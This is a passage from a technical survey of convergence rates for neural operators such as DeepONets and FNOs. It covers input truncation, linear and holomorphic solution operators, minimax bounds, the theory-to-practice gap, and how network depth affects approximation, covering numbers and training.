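The ranking depends on the assumptions and proofs as much as on the architectures. With rougher inputs (α = 1), the transformer's exponent becomes −1/26, a slower decay than the autoencoder's −1/24. Yan and colleagues stress that their exponents are upper bounds from one construction, not predictions for every trained network. In their experiments, the error did fall more slowly for input families with more parameters, as a later section describes.

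### Random fields have infinitely many coordinates

In much applied work, no finite b describes the inputs exactly. Subedi and Tewari note that applied papers often draw input functions from Gaussian processes, as in the Burgers experiment. The covariance eigenvalues of such a process are typically all positive, so every direction contributes to the inputs. The coefficients are also unbounded, whereas the theorems above assume bounded inputs. This matters little in practice, since a Gaussian coefficient lies more than five standard deviations from its mean less than once in a million draws.

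The usual reply to the first problem is truncation: keep b coefficients and ignore the rest. If the operator has Lipschitz constant K, discarding part of the input changes the output by at most K times the size of that part. With covariance eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, …, the bound becomes roughly

E ≤ C n^(−1/(2+b)) + K (λ_(b+1) + λ_(b+2) + …)^(1/2).

The first term is the error of learning a function of b variables, leaving aside the output encoding. The second is the truncation error, which more data cannot reduce while b stays fixed.

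The square root matters. Seven coefficients account for 99.6 percent of the variance of the Burgers inputs, but the typical size of the remainder is still 6.5 percent of the typical size of the input. Keeping more coefficients shrinks the remainder but slows the learning. With C = K = 1, the bound for these inputs is:

| Coefficients kept, b | Truncation error | Bound, n = 1,000 | Bound, n = 10^6 | Bound, n = 10^12 |
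|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.227 | 0.479 | 0.290 | 0.231 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.492 | 0.259 | 0.139 |
| 7 | 0.075 | 0.539 | 0.291 | 0.122 |
| 9 | 0.053 | 0.586 | 0.337 | 0.134 |

The best b is 3 for a thousand samples, 5 for a million and 7 for a trillion. For any fixed b, the bound eventually levels off at the truncation error. If b grows with n, the bound keeps falling, but more and more slowly. The best values in the table correspond to an exponent of about 0.09 between a thousand and a million samples, and about 0.05 between a million and a trillion.

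How fast b should grow depends on the eigenvalues. If λ_j = j^(−τ), the truncation error is about b^(−(τ−1)/2). Matching it with n^(−1/(2+b)) gives a b of order log n / log log n and an error of order

(log n / log log n)^(−(τ−1)/2),

provided that C grows only moderately with b. If the eigenvalues fall exponentially, b is of order √(log n) and the error falls as exp(−C′√(log n)), where C′ is another constant. Both are the rates of the cell-averaging method in the previous section. Truncation is therefore a way to reach those rates, and it cannot restore a power law for all Lipschitz operators.

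The rate of (log n)^(−s/(2d₁)) mentioned earlier for functions with s derivatives also comes from truncation. Liu and colleagues obtain it from a truncation error of order b^(−s/d₁) by choosing b = √(log n). Their derivation requires n to exceed about 10^798, because the squared bound also contains a factor of (log n)^6 that becomes negligible only at that size. The result is asymptotic and does not directly apply to an experiment with thousands of samples.

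The truncation term also overestimates the error for many operators, because the Lipschitz condition allows every discarded direction to affect the output as much as those kept. In Burgers' equation with ν = 0.1, viscosity alone would shrink a wave with four periods by a factor of exp(−63) by time 1. Such a wave can still influence slower waves through the nonlinear term, but only briefly. The solution at time 1 therefore depends far less on fine detail in the input than the truncation bound allows. Liu and colleagues also analyse operators that depend on only a few directions among the encoded coefficients. For these operators, the number of those directions determines the exponent, even when the encoder keeps many more.

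## Linear, very smooth and efficiently representable operators

No method learns every Lipschitz operator at a power-law rate when the inputs have infinitely many coordinates. We can still get a power law for such inputs if we assume that the operator is linear, that it is holomorphic, or that small FNOs approximate it well. The theorems below bound the root-mean-square error instead of the average distance, a difference that matters only for the limits on FNOs.

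### Linear operators

The solution operator of the heat equation multiplies the j-th wave in the initial temperature by a fixed factor g_j. Learning it means learning a list of numbers, which is far easier than learning a function of infinitely many variables. de Hoop, Kovachki and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence Rates for Learning Linear Operators from Noisy Data*, study operators of this kind. They assume that the basis functions (here the waves) are known and the factors are not. If x_j is the j-th coefficient of an input, the j-th coefficient of its output is

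y_j = g_j x_j + noise,

where the noise has the same standard deviation σ for every j. Without noise, a single input with no zero coefficients would reveal every factor.

Suppose the standard deviation of x_j falls as j^(−α) and the factors behave as j^(−h). A simple estimate shows how the two exponents set the rate:

1. Fit g_j to the n pairs by least squares. The mean squared error of the fitted factor is about σ² j^(2α)/n. It is large for high frequencies because the inputs contain little of them.
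2. On a new input, the error in g_j gets multiplied by x_j, whose mean square is j^(−2α). The powers of j cancel, so each fitted factor adds about σ²/n to the squared error.
3. Fit the first J factors and set the others to zero. The omitted terms add about J^(1−2(α+h)).
4. Ignoring constants, J/n and J^(1−2(α+h)) are equal when J = n^(1/(2(α+h))).

The error therefore falls as n to the power

−(1/2 − 1/(4(α+h))).

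The sum α + h is the decay exponent of the output coefficients. Smoother outputs bring the rate closer to the Monte Carlo rate, whether the smoothness comes from the inputs or from the operator. The theorem of de Hoop and colleagues gives the same exponent, up to an arbitrarily small loss. Here it is for three operators in one dimension:

| Operator | h | Exponent of n, α = 2 | Exponent of n, α = 4.5 |
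|---|---|---|---|
| Solve −u″ = f for u | 2 | −0.44 | −0.46 |
| Return the input unchanged | 0 | −0.38 | −0.44 |
| Compute −u″ from u | −2 | outputs too rough | −0.40 |

The Burgers initial conditions have α = 2. Differentiating them twice gives outputs of infinite average size, so the theorem does not apply.

De Hoop and colleagues use a Bayesian estimate instead of cutting off the list of factors. They give g_j a Gaussian prior with standard deviation j^(−ρ), which pulls poorly determined factors towards zero. Choosing ρ = h gives the best rate, with an exponent of −0.44 when α = h = 2. The exponent changes only to −0.42 if the factors are assumed to be rougher (ρ = 1), but to −0.29 if they are assumed to be much smoother (ρ = 4).

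The training inputs need not resemble the test inputs. If the test coefficients decay as j^(−α′), with α′ less than α + 1/2, the exponent becomes

−(α′ + h − 1/2)/(2(α + h)).

Rougher training inputs then help, because they contain more of the high frequencies and so reveal the later factors. With h = 2 and α′ = 2, for example, the exponent is −0.35 for smooth training inputs with α = 3 and −0.47 for rough ones with α = 1.75. If the test inputs change along with the training inputs, smoother inputs are better, because the outputs are then smoother too.

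Knowing the basis in advance is a strong assumption, but symmetry sometimes justifies it. If shifting the input only shifts the output by the same amount, sine and cosine waves can serve as the basis. Two examples are the blurring of a periodic image by an unknown filter and, in electrical imaging, the map from voltages to currents on the edge of a disc whose conductivity depends only on the distance from the centre.

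### What holomorphy adds

A nonlinear operator needs some other restriction on how it can depend on its infinitely many inputs. A single input number c between −1 and 1 shows how holomorphy supplies one. Suppose c changes the conductivity of a uniform rod by up to 50 percent, so that the temperature solves

−(1 + 0.5c) u″ = f.

The solution is proportional to 1/(1 + 0.5c), which is smooth until c reaches −2, where the conductivity vanishes. We can expand it in Legendre polynomials, which are uncorrelated when c is uniformly distributed. The coefficients shrink by a factor of about 3.7 per degree because the singularity at −2 lies well outside the range of c. If c changes the conductivity by only 5 percent, the singularity moves to −20 and the factor rises to about 40, so an input with a weak influence needs very few polynomial terms.

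Now let the input be a function

u = c₁ψ₁ + 2^(−α) c₂ψ₂ + 3^(−α) c₃ψ₃ + …,

with fixed basis functions ψ_j, independent c_j spread uniformly between −1 and 1, and α above 1. A holomorphic operator on such inputs is a sum of products of Legendre polynomials in the c_j. The later coordinates have weak influences, so most products that involve them have tiny coefficients. As Hoang, Wang and Zech (2026), in *Minimax Operator Learning for Holomorphic Maps between Hilbert Spaces*, recount, the i-th coefficient is at most of order i^(−α) when the products are suitably ordered, up to an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent. Keeping N of them leaves an error of about

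N^(−(α−1/2)).

This is a power law in infinitely many dimensions. Lipschitz operators do not have one because far too many polynomials can have large coefficients.

Many papers describe the decay with a number p between 0 and 1. A sequence of influences b₁, b₂, … is p-summable if b₁^p + b₂^p + … is finite. For b_j = j^(−α), this requires p > 1/α, so 1/p plays the role of α. Influences that fall slightly faster than 1/j² correspond to p = 1/2, and a smaller p means faster decay. In this notation, the error from keeping N terms is N^(−(1/p−1/2)).

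The output is also a function, so it must be truncated as well. If keeping N of its coefficients leaves an error of N^(−t), the approximation error with N numbers in total falls as N^(−a), where a is the smaller of α − 1/2 and t.

### Holomorphic operators from noisy data

*Statistical Learning Theory for Neural Operators* (Reinhardt, Wang and Zech, 2024) turns this approximation result into a convergence rate in n. Its architecture, FrameNet, works like PCA-Net but uses bases chosen in advance instead of computed from the data. The training outputs contain random noise. The proof balances approximation error against metric entropy, as in proofs for ordinary functions, and assumes that training finds the network that best fits the training data.

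The result depends on whether the network is sparse, with most of its weights fixed at zero. A sparse network with about N nonzero weights reaches an error of N^(−a), and its metric entropy is about N, up to logarithms. The usual balance gives

N = n^(1/(2a+1)) and an error of n^(−a/(2a+1)).

A fully connected network of width N has about N² weights, again up to logarithms. The additional weights do not improve the approximation error in the proof, but they raise the entropy to N². The balance is now N^(−2a) = N²/n, which gives

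N = n^(1/(2a+2)) and an error of n^(−a/(2a+2)).

The survey by Brugiapaglia and colleagues combines the width for sparse networks, n^(1/(2a+1)), with the exponent for fully connected networks, and the two do not balance. For a = 3/2, the survey's width is n^(1/4), which gives a fully connected network an entropy of about n^(1/2) and an error bound of only n^(−0.25). The original theorem's narrower width, n^(1/5), gives a bound of n^(−0.3), and a sparse network of width n^(1/4) improves this to n^(−0.375).

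Sparse networks have the better guarantee, but Reinhardt and colleagues note that practitioners often prefer fully connected ones, partly because training a sparse network can end in a bad local minimum.

Both exponents approach −1/2 as a grows but never pass it. In their survey, Brugiapaglia and colleagues asked whether this barrier comes from the noise or from the method of proof. Hoang and colleagues showed that it comes from the noise, because with random noise no method can improve on n^(−a/(2a+1)) by more than an arbitrarily small amount in the exponent.

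Their hard examples are surprisingly simple. Choose a plus or minus sign for each of the first N input coefficients, add up the signed coefficients, and multiply a fixed output function by a small multiple of the sum. Each choice of signs gives a linear operator. Two choices that differ in a fixed fraction of the signs give operators about N^(−(α−1/2)) apart, and there are exponentially many such choices. When α − 1/2 is no larger than t, the metric entropy at radius ε is therefore at least of order

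ε^(−1/(α−1/2)) = ε^(−1/a),

and Hoang and colleagues prove an almost matching upper bound. For Lipschitz operators, by contrast, the entropy grows exponentially in a power of 1/ε. Since n noisy outputs supply information of order nε² about operators that differ by ε, setting nε² = ε^(−1/a) gives ε = n^(−a/(2a+1)).

If the roughness of the outputs is the bottleneck (t below α − 1/2), the hard examples are constant operators, which return the same unknown function for every input, so the only difficulty is removing noise from that function. In either case, nonlinearity does not worsen the error exponent for holomorphic operators, because the hardest of them to learn are linear or constant.

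The lower bound applies to a slightly larger class than the one Reinhardt and colleagues originally considered. Operators in the larger class need to be bounded only on a smaller set of complex inputs. The upper bound also holds for this class, but it remains open whether the rate is also optimal for the original one.

For holomorphic operators, even the error on the worst input follows a power law. When α = 2 and the outputs are very smooth, the results of Hoang and colleagues imply that the best rate lies between n^(−1/4) and n^(−1/5).

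### Exact data and partly hand-built networks

With noise-free outputs, much faster rates are possible, because about N samples can be enough to determine N coefficients. The sample exponent can then equal the approximation exponent. A covering-number argument like the one used for FrameNet cannot show this, because part of its estimation term remains even without noise.

Adcock, Dexter and Moraga (2024) used a different approach, which Brugiapaglia and colleagues summarise. If the input and output coefficients decay fast enough, the error of their method is, with high probability, at most a constant times

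ñ^(−(1/p−1/2)) + σ, where ñ = n/(log n)⁴.

Here σ bounds the size of the error in each training output. Because p is below 1, the exponent 1/p − 1/2 is always above 1/2. For p = 1/2 the exponent is 3/2, so ten times as much exact data cuts the error by 97 percent, ignoring logarithms. With random noise and the corresponding α = 2, the optimal exponent is 3/8, so ten times as much data cuts the error by 58 percent.

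Reinhardt and colleagues assume random noise that averages out over many samples, whereas Adcock, Dexter and Moraga allow any error up to size σ, including one that shifts every output in the same direction, which more samples cannot remove. The second assumption suits data from a numerical solver, whose errors are systematic. To benefit from the fast rate, one has to refine the solver's grid as n grows, so that σ shrinks along with the first term.

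The logarithms also matter. With ten thousand samples, ñ is 1.4, and with a million it is 27. The theorem therefore guarantees little at the sizes of typical experiments, despite its large exponent.

The networks in the theorem are also unusual in that training can freely adjust only the last layer. The weights of all earlier layers come from a large but finite list prepared in advance, and each entry makes these layers approximate a particular set of orthogonal polynomials. The prediction is then a weighted sum of these approximate polynomials, and the only unknowns are the choice of entry and the weights in the sum. This allows the use of compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover many numbers from relatively few measurements when only a few of the numbers are large. The list does not depend on which inputs matter most, so a user need not know the sequence b beforehand.

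For fully trainable networks, in which training adjusts every layer, Adcock, Dexter and Moraga prove a weaker result. Infinitely many of the networks that minimise the training error achieve a similar accuracy, but others may not, and there is no guarantee that gradient descent finds a good one. Brugiapaglia and colleagues list faster-than-Monte-Carlo rates for these networks as an open problem, even for ordinary functions of finitely many variables.

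The rate cannot be improved. For every n, there is a p-summable sequence of influences for which no method that uses exact outputs at n inputs can guarantee an error below a constant times n^(−(1/p−1/2)). If the same sequence must be used for all n, this lower bound is smaller by a factor of (log 2n)^(2/p).

### Operators that small FNOs approximate well

Holomorphy is a demanding condition. Another way to get a power law is to define the class of operators by how well networks can approximate them. Kovachki and colleagues consider all operators that, for every m, an FNO of size m can approximate to within m^(−a) on a compact set of inputs. An FNO of size m has at most m retained frequencies, m channels and m layers, and no weight exceeds exp(m). When a is large, even small FNOs approximate the operator well.

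Brugiapaglia and colleagues combine this work with a later limit to bracket the best possible sample exponent for the class. With exact data, the smallest achievable root-mean-square error falls as n^(−β), where β satisfies

(1/2)/(1 + 8/a) ≤ β ≤ 1/2.

The lower end comes from analysing one method, which picks the FNO with the best fit to the data. An FNO within the cap can have m frequencies, m² pairs of channels and m layers, which makes m⁴ filter entries. Large weights and many layers raise the metric entropy further. The stated exponent is what results from balancing a squared approximation error of m^(−2a) against an estimation term of m^16/n:

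m = n^(1/(2a+16)), so the error is n^(−a/(2a+16)).

The exponent is only 1/18 for a = 1 and 1/4 for a = 8. Halving the error therefore takes 262,144 times as many samples in the first case and 16 times as many in the second. Brugiapaglia and colleagues suspect that the gap between the two exponents is mostly due to this method of proof, so the true exponent may be well above the lower one.

No method can guarantee a rate faster than n^(−1/2) for the whole class, even when a is arbitrarily large and the data are exact.

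### The theory-to-practice gap

An operator that a neural network can represent with few parameters can still require many samples to learn. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) prove this for ReLU networks, including DeepONets and FNOs, in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators*. For polynomials, by contrast, P samples can determine P coefficients, and the error falls at the same rate in samples as in parameters.

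The reason is that a small ReLU network can produce a single narrow bump anywhere it likes. Describing the bump takes few parameters, but finding it takes many samples. The argument for functions on a cube in d dimensions goes as follows:

1. Take any n sample points. Around each one, mark a cube with sides of n^(−1/d)/2. Together these cubes cover at most a fraction 2^(−d) of the whole, which is a quarter for d = 2 and a tenth of a percent for d = 10.
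2. Pick a random location. It probably lies outside all the marked cubes, so a bump about n^(−1/d)/4 wide on each side fits there without touching a sample.
3. Make the bump positive or negative at random. All n readings are zero either way, so, as in the earlier argument for exact data, the error for one of the two signs is at least the size of the bump.
4. The bump occupies a fraction of the cube proportional to 1/n. If its height is 1, its root-mean-square size is about n^(−1/2).

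A narrower bump needs larger weights or more layers, so it must also be lower to stay in the class. For a function of d variables, this weakens the limit on the convergence rate by an additional factor of at most n^(−1/d). The limit therefore allows rates up to n^(−1) for two variables, but only up to n^(−0.51) for a hundred. An operator has infinitely many input coordinates, so Grohs and colleagues can let d grow without bound, which removes the extra factor and leaves a limit of n^(−1/2).

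The earlier minimax argument for Lipschitz operators and exact data ruled out every power law by putting a bump in every empty cell. A small network cannot represent so many unrelated bumps. A single bump causes error on only a small share of the inputs, and a power law remains.

How much that share matters depends on how we average the error. A bump of height 1 on a fraction 1/n of the inputs has an average size of 1/n, so for the test error, which is a plain average, the ceiling is n^(−1) instead of n^(−1/2). For the q-th root of the average q-th power of the distance, Grohs and colleagues obtain a ceiling of n^(−1/q). For the error on the worst input, no power law is possible, because narrowing the bump does not reduce the error it causes there.

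When a = 10, halving the approximation error requires raising the cap m by only 7 percent, but halving the guaranteed root-mean-square error requires at least four times as many samples. At least four times as many are also needed when a = 100 or a = 1,000.

The ceiling does not apply to holomorphic operators because they cannot have a bump confined to the gaps between samples. A holomorphic function of one variable that is zero on some interval, however short, is zero everywhere. Samples in one region therefore constrain the operator in all others.

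The theorem covers only ReLU networks, and its proof depends on ReLU's special property that scaling the input by a positive number scales the output by the same number. Most FNOs in use have smooth activation functions such as GELU. Grohs and colleagues report that nobody has proved a gap for smooth activations, even for ordinary functions rather than operators. They expect the gap to persist if the operators must also be Lipschitz. The ceiling also does not predict the results for a particular equation, so it does not explain the slopes near −1/2 in some of the experiments described later.

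### Which equations belong to which class

The same equation can be linear or nonlinear, depending on which function is the input. Darcy flow, a model of water seeping through porous ground, satisfies

−∇·(k∇u) = f,

where k is the conductivity of the ground, u the pressure and f the source of water. The map from f to u is linear. The map from k to u, the usual one in operator learning, is nonlinear but holomorphic, as long as the conductivity stays above some positive minimum.

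Reinhardt and colleagues derive an explicit rate for this second map. If k has r square-integrable derivatives on a two-dimensional periodic domain, with r above 4, the error of a sparse FrameNet falls as n to the power −(1/2 − 1/r), up to an arbitrarily small loss. With r = 6, the exponent is −0.33, and halving the error takes eight times as much data. In three dimensions, the exponent for the same r is −0.23, and halving the error takes 21 times as much data. Dimension still matters, but far less than for Lipschitz operators. The smoothness requirement excludes many realistic cases. For example, k jumps where sand meets rock, so it does not have even one square-integrable derivative.

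There are many other holomorphic examples. Reinhardt and colleagues cite proofs for general elliptic equations, the Helmholtz equation for waves of a single frequency, Maxwell's equations and the steady Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, where the input is the shape of the domain. Hoang and colleagues add parabolic equations, which describe diffusion over time.

The solution operator of viscous Burgers' equation is also holomorphic, because its explicit formula combines an exponential, a linear filter and a division by a positive function, all of which have convergent power series near real initial conditions. If the j-th input coefficient were bounded by a multiple of j^(−2), the optimal rate for noisy data over the corresponding holomorphic class would be n^(−0.375). The coefficients of the usual Burgers inputs decay at this rate, but they are Gaussian and therefore unbounded, so the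 theorem does not strictly cover them.

Without viscosity, the equation loses this property. Its solutions develop shocks, which are sudden jumps in velocity, and a small change δ in the initial condition can move a jump by a distance proportional to δ. The L² distance between the old and new solutions is then proportional to √δ, so the operator is not Lipschitz and therefore not holomorphic. Lanthaler and colleagues nevertheless proved that DeepONets of moderate size can represent it.

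| Solution operator | Linear | Holomorphic | Moderate network size proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat equation, from the initial temperature | yes | yes | yes |
| Darcy flow, from a smooth conductivity | no | yes | yes |
| Viscous Burgers' equation, from the initial velocity | no | yes | yes |
| Conservation law with shocks, from the initial state | no | no | yes |

The last column refers to networks in general. It is harder to show that an operator belongs to the FNO class, because the definition doesn't include a property of the equation that one could check. Instead, one has to construct suitable FNOs for each equation, typically by imitating a conventional solver. This is easy for the heat equation, because a single filter solves it almost exactly. Brugiapaglia and colleagues note that no one has yet proved whether FNOs approximate holomorphic operators well in general.

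## What network depth does

The rates so far give the error as a function of the number of parameters P or the number of samples n. The depth L also matters, in three ways. Approximation proofs need a certain number of layers to construct an accurate network. Extra layers increase the covering number of the network class, which weakens the guarantee for a given amount of data. Deep networks are also harder to train.

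### Layers that multiply

In the DeepONet constructions of Liu and colleagues, most of the layers perform multiplication. A bump in D variables is a product of D one-dimensional bumps. Each one equals 1 near its centre and falls linearly to 0 on either side. A ReLU network can reproduce a one-dimensional bump exactly because its graph consists of straight pieces. The product of two such bumps is curved, so the network can only approximate it.

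Multiplication reduces to squaring, since xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2. To square a number between 0 and 1, let g be the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Then

x² = x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 − g(g(g(x)))/64 − …

Each additional application of g adds one layer and doubles the number of straight pieces. Stopping after s terms leaves an error of at most 4^(−(s+1)), so nine terms bring it below one millionth. A network with a single hidden layer would need more than 350 neurons for the same accuracy, because each neuron adds only one corner to the graph. In general, multiplying to accuracy δ takes about log(1/δ) layers.

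Liu and colleagues carry out the D − 1 multiplications for a bump one after another, which takes about D log(1/δ) layers. They also need a very small δ, because their proof adds up the errors of all the bumps, and there are about (√D/ε)^D of them. This makes log(1/δ) roughly D log(D/ε), and the total depth is about

L ≈ D² log(D/ε).

If b coefficients describe every input, D stays fixed at b and the branch network's depth grows only as log(1/ε). For general Lipschitz operators, D is the number of sensors, about ε^(−d₁), and the branch network's depth grows as ε^(−2d₁) log(1/ε). The trunk network's depth grows as log(1/ε) in both cases because its input is a point in the d₂-dimensional output domain.

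The table leaves out constants, including a factor of b² in the second column:

| Error ε | b known coefficients | General, d₁ = 1 | General, d₁ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 230 | 23,000 |
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 1,200 | 480,000 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 46,000 | 460 million |

### Why there is no separate power law in depth

Solving the general formula for ε gives an error of about L^(−1/(2d₁)), apart from logarithms. When d₁ = 1, the error therefore halves when the number of layers quadruples. This power law describes depth changing along with the width and the size of the weights, because the theorem sets all three from the same ε. Halving the error from 0.1 to 0.05 also raises the number of bumps, with the factor √D included, from about 10^15 to about 10^39. The proof gives no reason to think that the extra layers would help without the extra bumps.

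Most of these layers are not even necessary. We can divide each grid cell into simplices (triangles when D = 2) and use bumps that are linear on each simplex. Such a bump is the smallest of about D² linear functions, cut off at zero. A ReLU network can compute the smaller of two numbers exactly:

min(a, b) = a − ReLU(a − b).

It takes about 2 log₂ D rounds to compare the functions in pairs, then compare the winners, and so on. For D = 10, seven rounds are enough, whatever the accuracy. The grid is still about as fine as before, so the error falls at the same rate in P. The depths in the table are therefore sufficient for Lipschitz operators but far from necessary.

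Multiplication is more useful for smoother targets. The usual proofs approximate a function with several derivatives by a polynomial in each grid cell, and evaluating these polynomials requires multiplication. Depth reduces the number of parameters needed for this, as it does for x².

### Fourier layers as solver steps

Each layer of an FNO can carry out one iteration of a conventional solver. *Universal Fourier Neural Operators for periodic homogenization problems in linear elasticity* (2025) constructs such networks without training to compute how a composite of stiff and soft materials deforms. In each iteration, the solver multiplies the strain at every point by a local stiffness, then applies a fixed filter to the Fourier coefficients. One Fourier layer performs both operations, and a small ReLU network inside it does the multiplication.

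The number of Fourier layers then depends on how fast the solver converges. Doubling the ratio between the largest and smallest stiffness doubles the number of iterations, and so the number of Fourier layers. The depth of the inner networks also affects the number of iterations. At a stiffness ratio of 96, an FNO with inner networks of depth 7 needs almost 21 times as many iterations as the solver. With depth 9 it needs about 15 percent more than the solver, and with depth 11 practically the same number.

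A simple model explains why both depths matter. Suppose each layer multiplies the remaining error by a factor ρ below 1, while its inner network adds a new error of at most δ. If the initial error is e₀, the error after L layers is at most

ρ^L e₀ + δ/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.9, every 22 layers reduce the first term by a factor of ten. The second term is 10δ at any depth, so the error falls exponentially with depth and then levels off, which is again not a power law. In the elasticity problem, a poor inner network can also slow or prevent convergence.

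FNOs trained on data often have only about four Fourier layers. If the solver needs dozens of iterations, such a network cannot be performing one iteration per layer, so the construction does little to explain how the trained network works.

### How depth raises the covering number

As an earlier section showed, the metric entropy of a class of ReLU networks grows like P × L, up to logarithmic factors, because deeper networks magnify rounding errors in their weights.

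At a fixed parameter count, additional layers have to be narrower, which offsets part of the increase. The table applies the entropy bound to networks with P = 100,000, weights of at most 1 and a tolerance of 0.001:

| Layers L | Width | Entropy per parameter | Samples for the same estimation term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 158 | 41 | 1 |
| 16 | 79 | 92 | 2.3 times |
| 64 | 40 | 259 | 6.3 times |

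A network with sixteen times as many layers therefore requires about six times as much data for the same guarantee, unless its approximation error is smaller.

People usually add layers to an FNO without reducing the number of channels or frequencies. In the class that Chandramoorthy and colleagues analyse, the limit on the parameter count is then proportional to the depth. Doubling the depth doubles the number of weights, and by the rounding argument each weight needs up to about twice as many digits, so the entropy bound roughly quadruples.

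Depth also accounts for much of the logarithmic factor in the DeepONet rate for inputs with b coefficients. The full bound of Liu and colleagues on the test error is a multiple of

n^(−1/(2+b+d₂)) (log n)^(3/2).

Before the square root is taken, this expression contains three factors of log n. The first arises because each bump has about log(1/ε) layers, and therefore about that many parameters. The second arises because those layers also raise the entropy per parameter. The third comes from the width and the size of the weights.

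These logarithms have a large effect. For b = 10 and d₂ = 2, the bound increases with n until n reaches e^21, about 1.3 billion samples, and then falls. With the shallower bumps described above, the same argument would leave only one logarithm before the square root, and the bound would start to fall at about 1,100 samples. The long delay comes from the proof, so we should not expect to see it in the error of a trained DeepONet.

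For general Lipschitz operators, depth and weight size together multiply the entropy by about ε^(−3d₁). When d₁ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 1,000, which is small compared with the number of bumps, 10^15.

### Skipping layers at random

Bounds based on the size of the weights can grow even faster with depth, because they multiply one factor per layer. *Out-of-distributional risk bounds for neural operators with applications to the Helmholtz equation* (Lara Benitez, Furuya and colleagues, 2024) avoids this growth with stochastic depth, which skips layers at random during training.

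Their network has skip connections, meaning that each layer adds its result to its own input. If v is the input to layer ℓ and F_ℓ(v) is the layer's result, the output is roughly

v + X_ℓ F_ℓ(v).

Here X_ℓ is a random switch that equals 1 with probability p_ℓ and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the input passes through unchanged.

Suppose F_ℓ magnifies the difference between two inputs by at most a factor c. The whole layer then magnifies it by at most 1 + c when the switch is on and leaves it unchanged when the switch is off. Averaged over independent switches, the magnification through L layers is at most

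(1 + p₁c)(1 + p₂c) … (1 + p_L c) ≤ exp(c(p₁ + … + p_L)).

If every layer is always on and c = 1, the product is 2^L, or 1,024 for ten layers. If p_ℓ = 1/ℓ² instead, the product stays below 3.7 however many layers there are. Lara Benitez and colleagues prove that their bound on the expected Rademacher complexity also stays below a fixed value as L grows if p_ℓ falls as ℓ^(−(1+a)) for some positive a, whereas their bounds for other neural operators grow without limit.

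This guarantee covers deep networks only if most of their layers rarely run. The average number of active layers is p₁ + p₂ + …, and this sum is finite for every sequence that meets the condition. When p_ℓ = 1/ℓ², the sum is less than 1.65, so a network with a hundred layers would use fewer than two of them per training step on average. Keeping each layer with a constant probability of 0.9 does not meet the condition, and for c = 1 the product then grows as 1.9^L.

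The complexity bound also falls as the number of samples n grows, unlike the earlier FNO bound of Kim and Kang. The rate is n^(−1/(q+1)), where q is roughly twice the dimension of the spatial domain, or about n^(−1/5) in two dimensions and n^(−1/7) in three. The factor of two arises because each layer contains a kernel, a function of two points that determines how much the input at one affects the output at the other.

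Lara Benitez and colleagues tested their architecture on the Helmholtz equation, learning the map from wave speed to the resulting wave. The architecture had a smaller test error than a standard FNO and performed better on inputs unlike the training data. But it also rearranges the operations within a layer and adds skip connections and normalisation, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth. Benitez and colleagues caution that their bounds rely on loose estimates of how much the network can magnify differences between inputs, and so do not fully explain the results on unfamiliar inputs.

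### Experiments that vary depth

There is little experimental evidence on depth in neural operators. Most scaling studies vary the width and keep the number of layers, L, fixed, and the few observations about depth do not provide a measured exponent in L.

One reason is that deep networks are hard to train. Gradient descent updates the first layer's weights using a gradient passed back through every later layer, and each of those layers rescales it. If each layer multiplies the gradient by 0.8, about half of it reaches the first layer of a four-layer network, but only about a thousandth reaches the first layer of a 32-layer network. Lara Benitez and colleagues cite earlier work by You and colleagues in which deep FNOs performed poorly on some nonlinear equations, even though FNOs can in principle approximate the operators involved.

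Skip connections help because they also carry the gradient back unchanged. *Fourier Neural Operators Explained* (2025), a practical guide, recommends them for this reason. It says that one or two Fourier layers are typically enough for smooth or weakly nonlinear operators, and that more layers help with strongly nonlinear ones until the accuracy levels off. The computation needed to run the network grows in proportion to the number of layers. The advice on depth is plausible, since a single filter solves the heat equation, but it is a rule of thumb and not the result of a controlled comparison.

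The difficulty of training has shaped the scaling studies. In *PDEInvBench*, Goel, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recover unknown quantities in an equation, such as the viscosity of a fluid, from its solutions. They compared FNO-based models with 0.5, 5 and 50 million parameters, increasing the number of channels from 16 to 64 to 200 and deliberately not going beyond four to six layers. The error on test data similar to the training data generally fell as the models grew, which is evidence about width rather than depth. They also tested a transformer with a standard configuration of four layers, but their model-size experiment used only the FNO.

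De Hoop and colleagues' curves of error against network size also show only the effect of width, because their parameter formulas all assume three hidden layers or three Fourier layers. They varied the width of their ordinary networks from 16 to 512 and the number of FNO channels from 2 to 32.

*Geometry-Conditioned Fourier Neural Operators for Cubic Nonlinear Schrodinger Dynamics on Periodic Domains* (2026) comes closer to a controlled test. The cubic Schrödinger equation describes waves that interact with themselves, and the FNO predicts the wave one time step at a time. The experiment changed the number of Fourier layers but not the retained frequencies, activation function, training data or optimisation settings. Depth clearly affected the error, but deeper networks were not consistently better. The paper suggests that too many layers may make optimisation harder and let errors build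 up over successive predictions.

Keeping the optimisation settings fixed makes this result hard to interpret. A learning rate that works for a shallow network may be too high for a deep one, so a larger error could reflect poor tuning instead of a disadvantage of depth. Adding layers also changes the parameter count unless the width is reduced. The FNO for Burgers' equation has four Fourier layers with 64 channels each. Going to eight layers doubles the number of filter weights, and keeping that number constant would mean reducing the channels to about 45. Depth therefore changes together with either size or width, and the two comparisons could give different answers.

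### Evidence from ordinary regression

A sweep in *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (Čadež and Kim, 2025) avoids most of this confusion, although it does not involve operators. Čadež and Kim trained networks to estimate a few physical parameters from simulated images of a magnetic material. In one experiment, they varied the number of hidden layers from one to five, with 16 neurons in each, and trained on between 224 and 114,688 images.

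The error followed a power law in n at every depth. The exponent was smaller with one or two hidden layers than with three, four or five, and it hardly changed from three to five. Extra parameters cannot explain the difference. A three-layer network of this width has about 320,000 parameters, nearly all in the connections from the image to the first layer, and another hidden layer adds only 272, less than 0.1 percent.

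The exponent also tended to rise with width. In networks with three hidden layers of 4 to 512 neurons each, it ranged from about 0.4 to 0.9 for the same physical parameter. These values are half those that Čadež and Kim report, because they measured the squared error.

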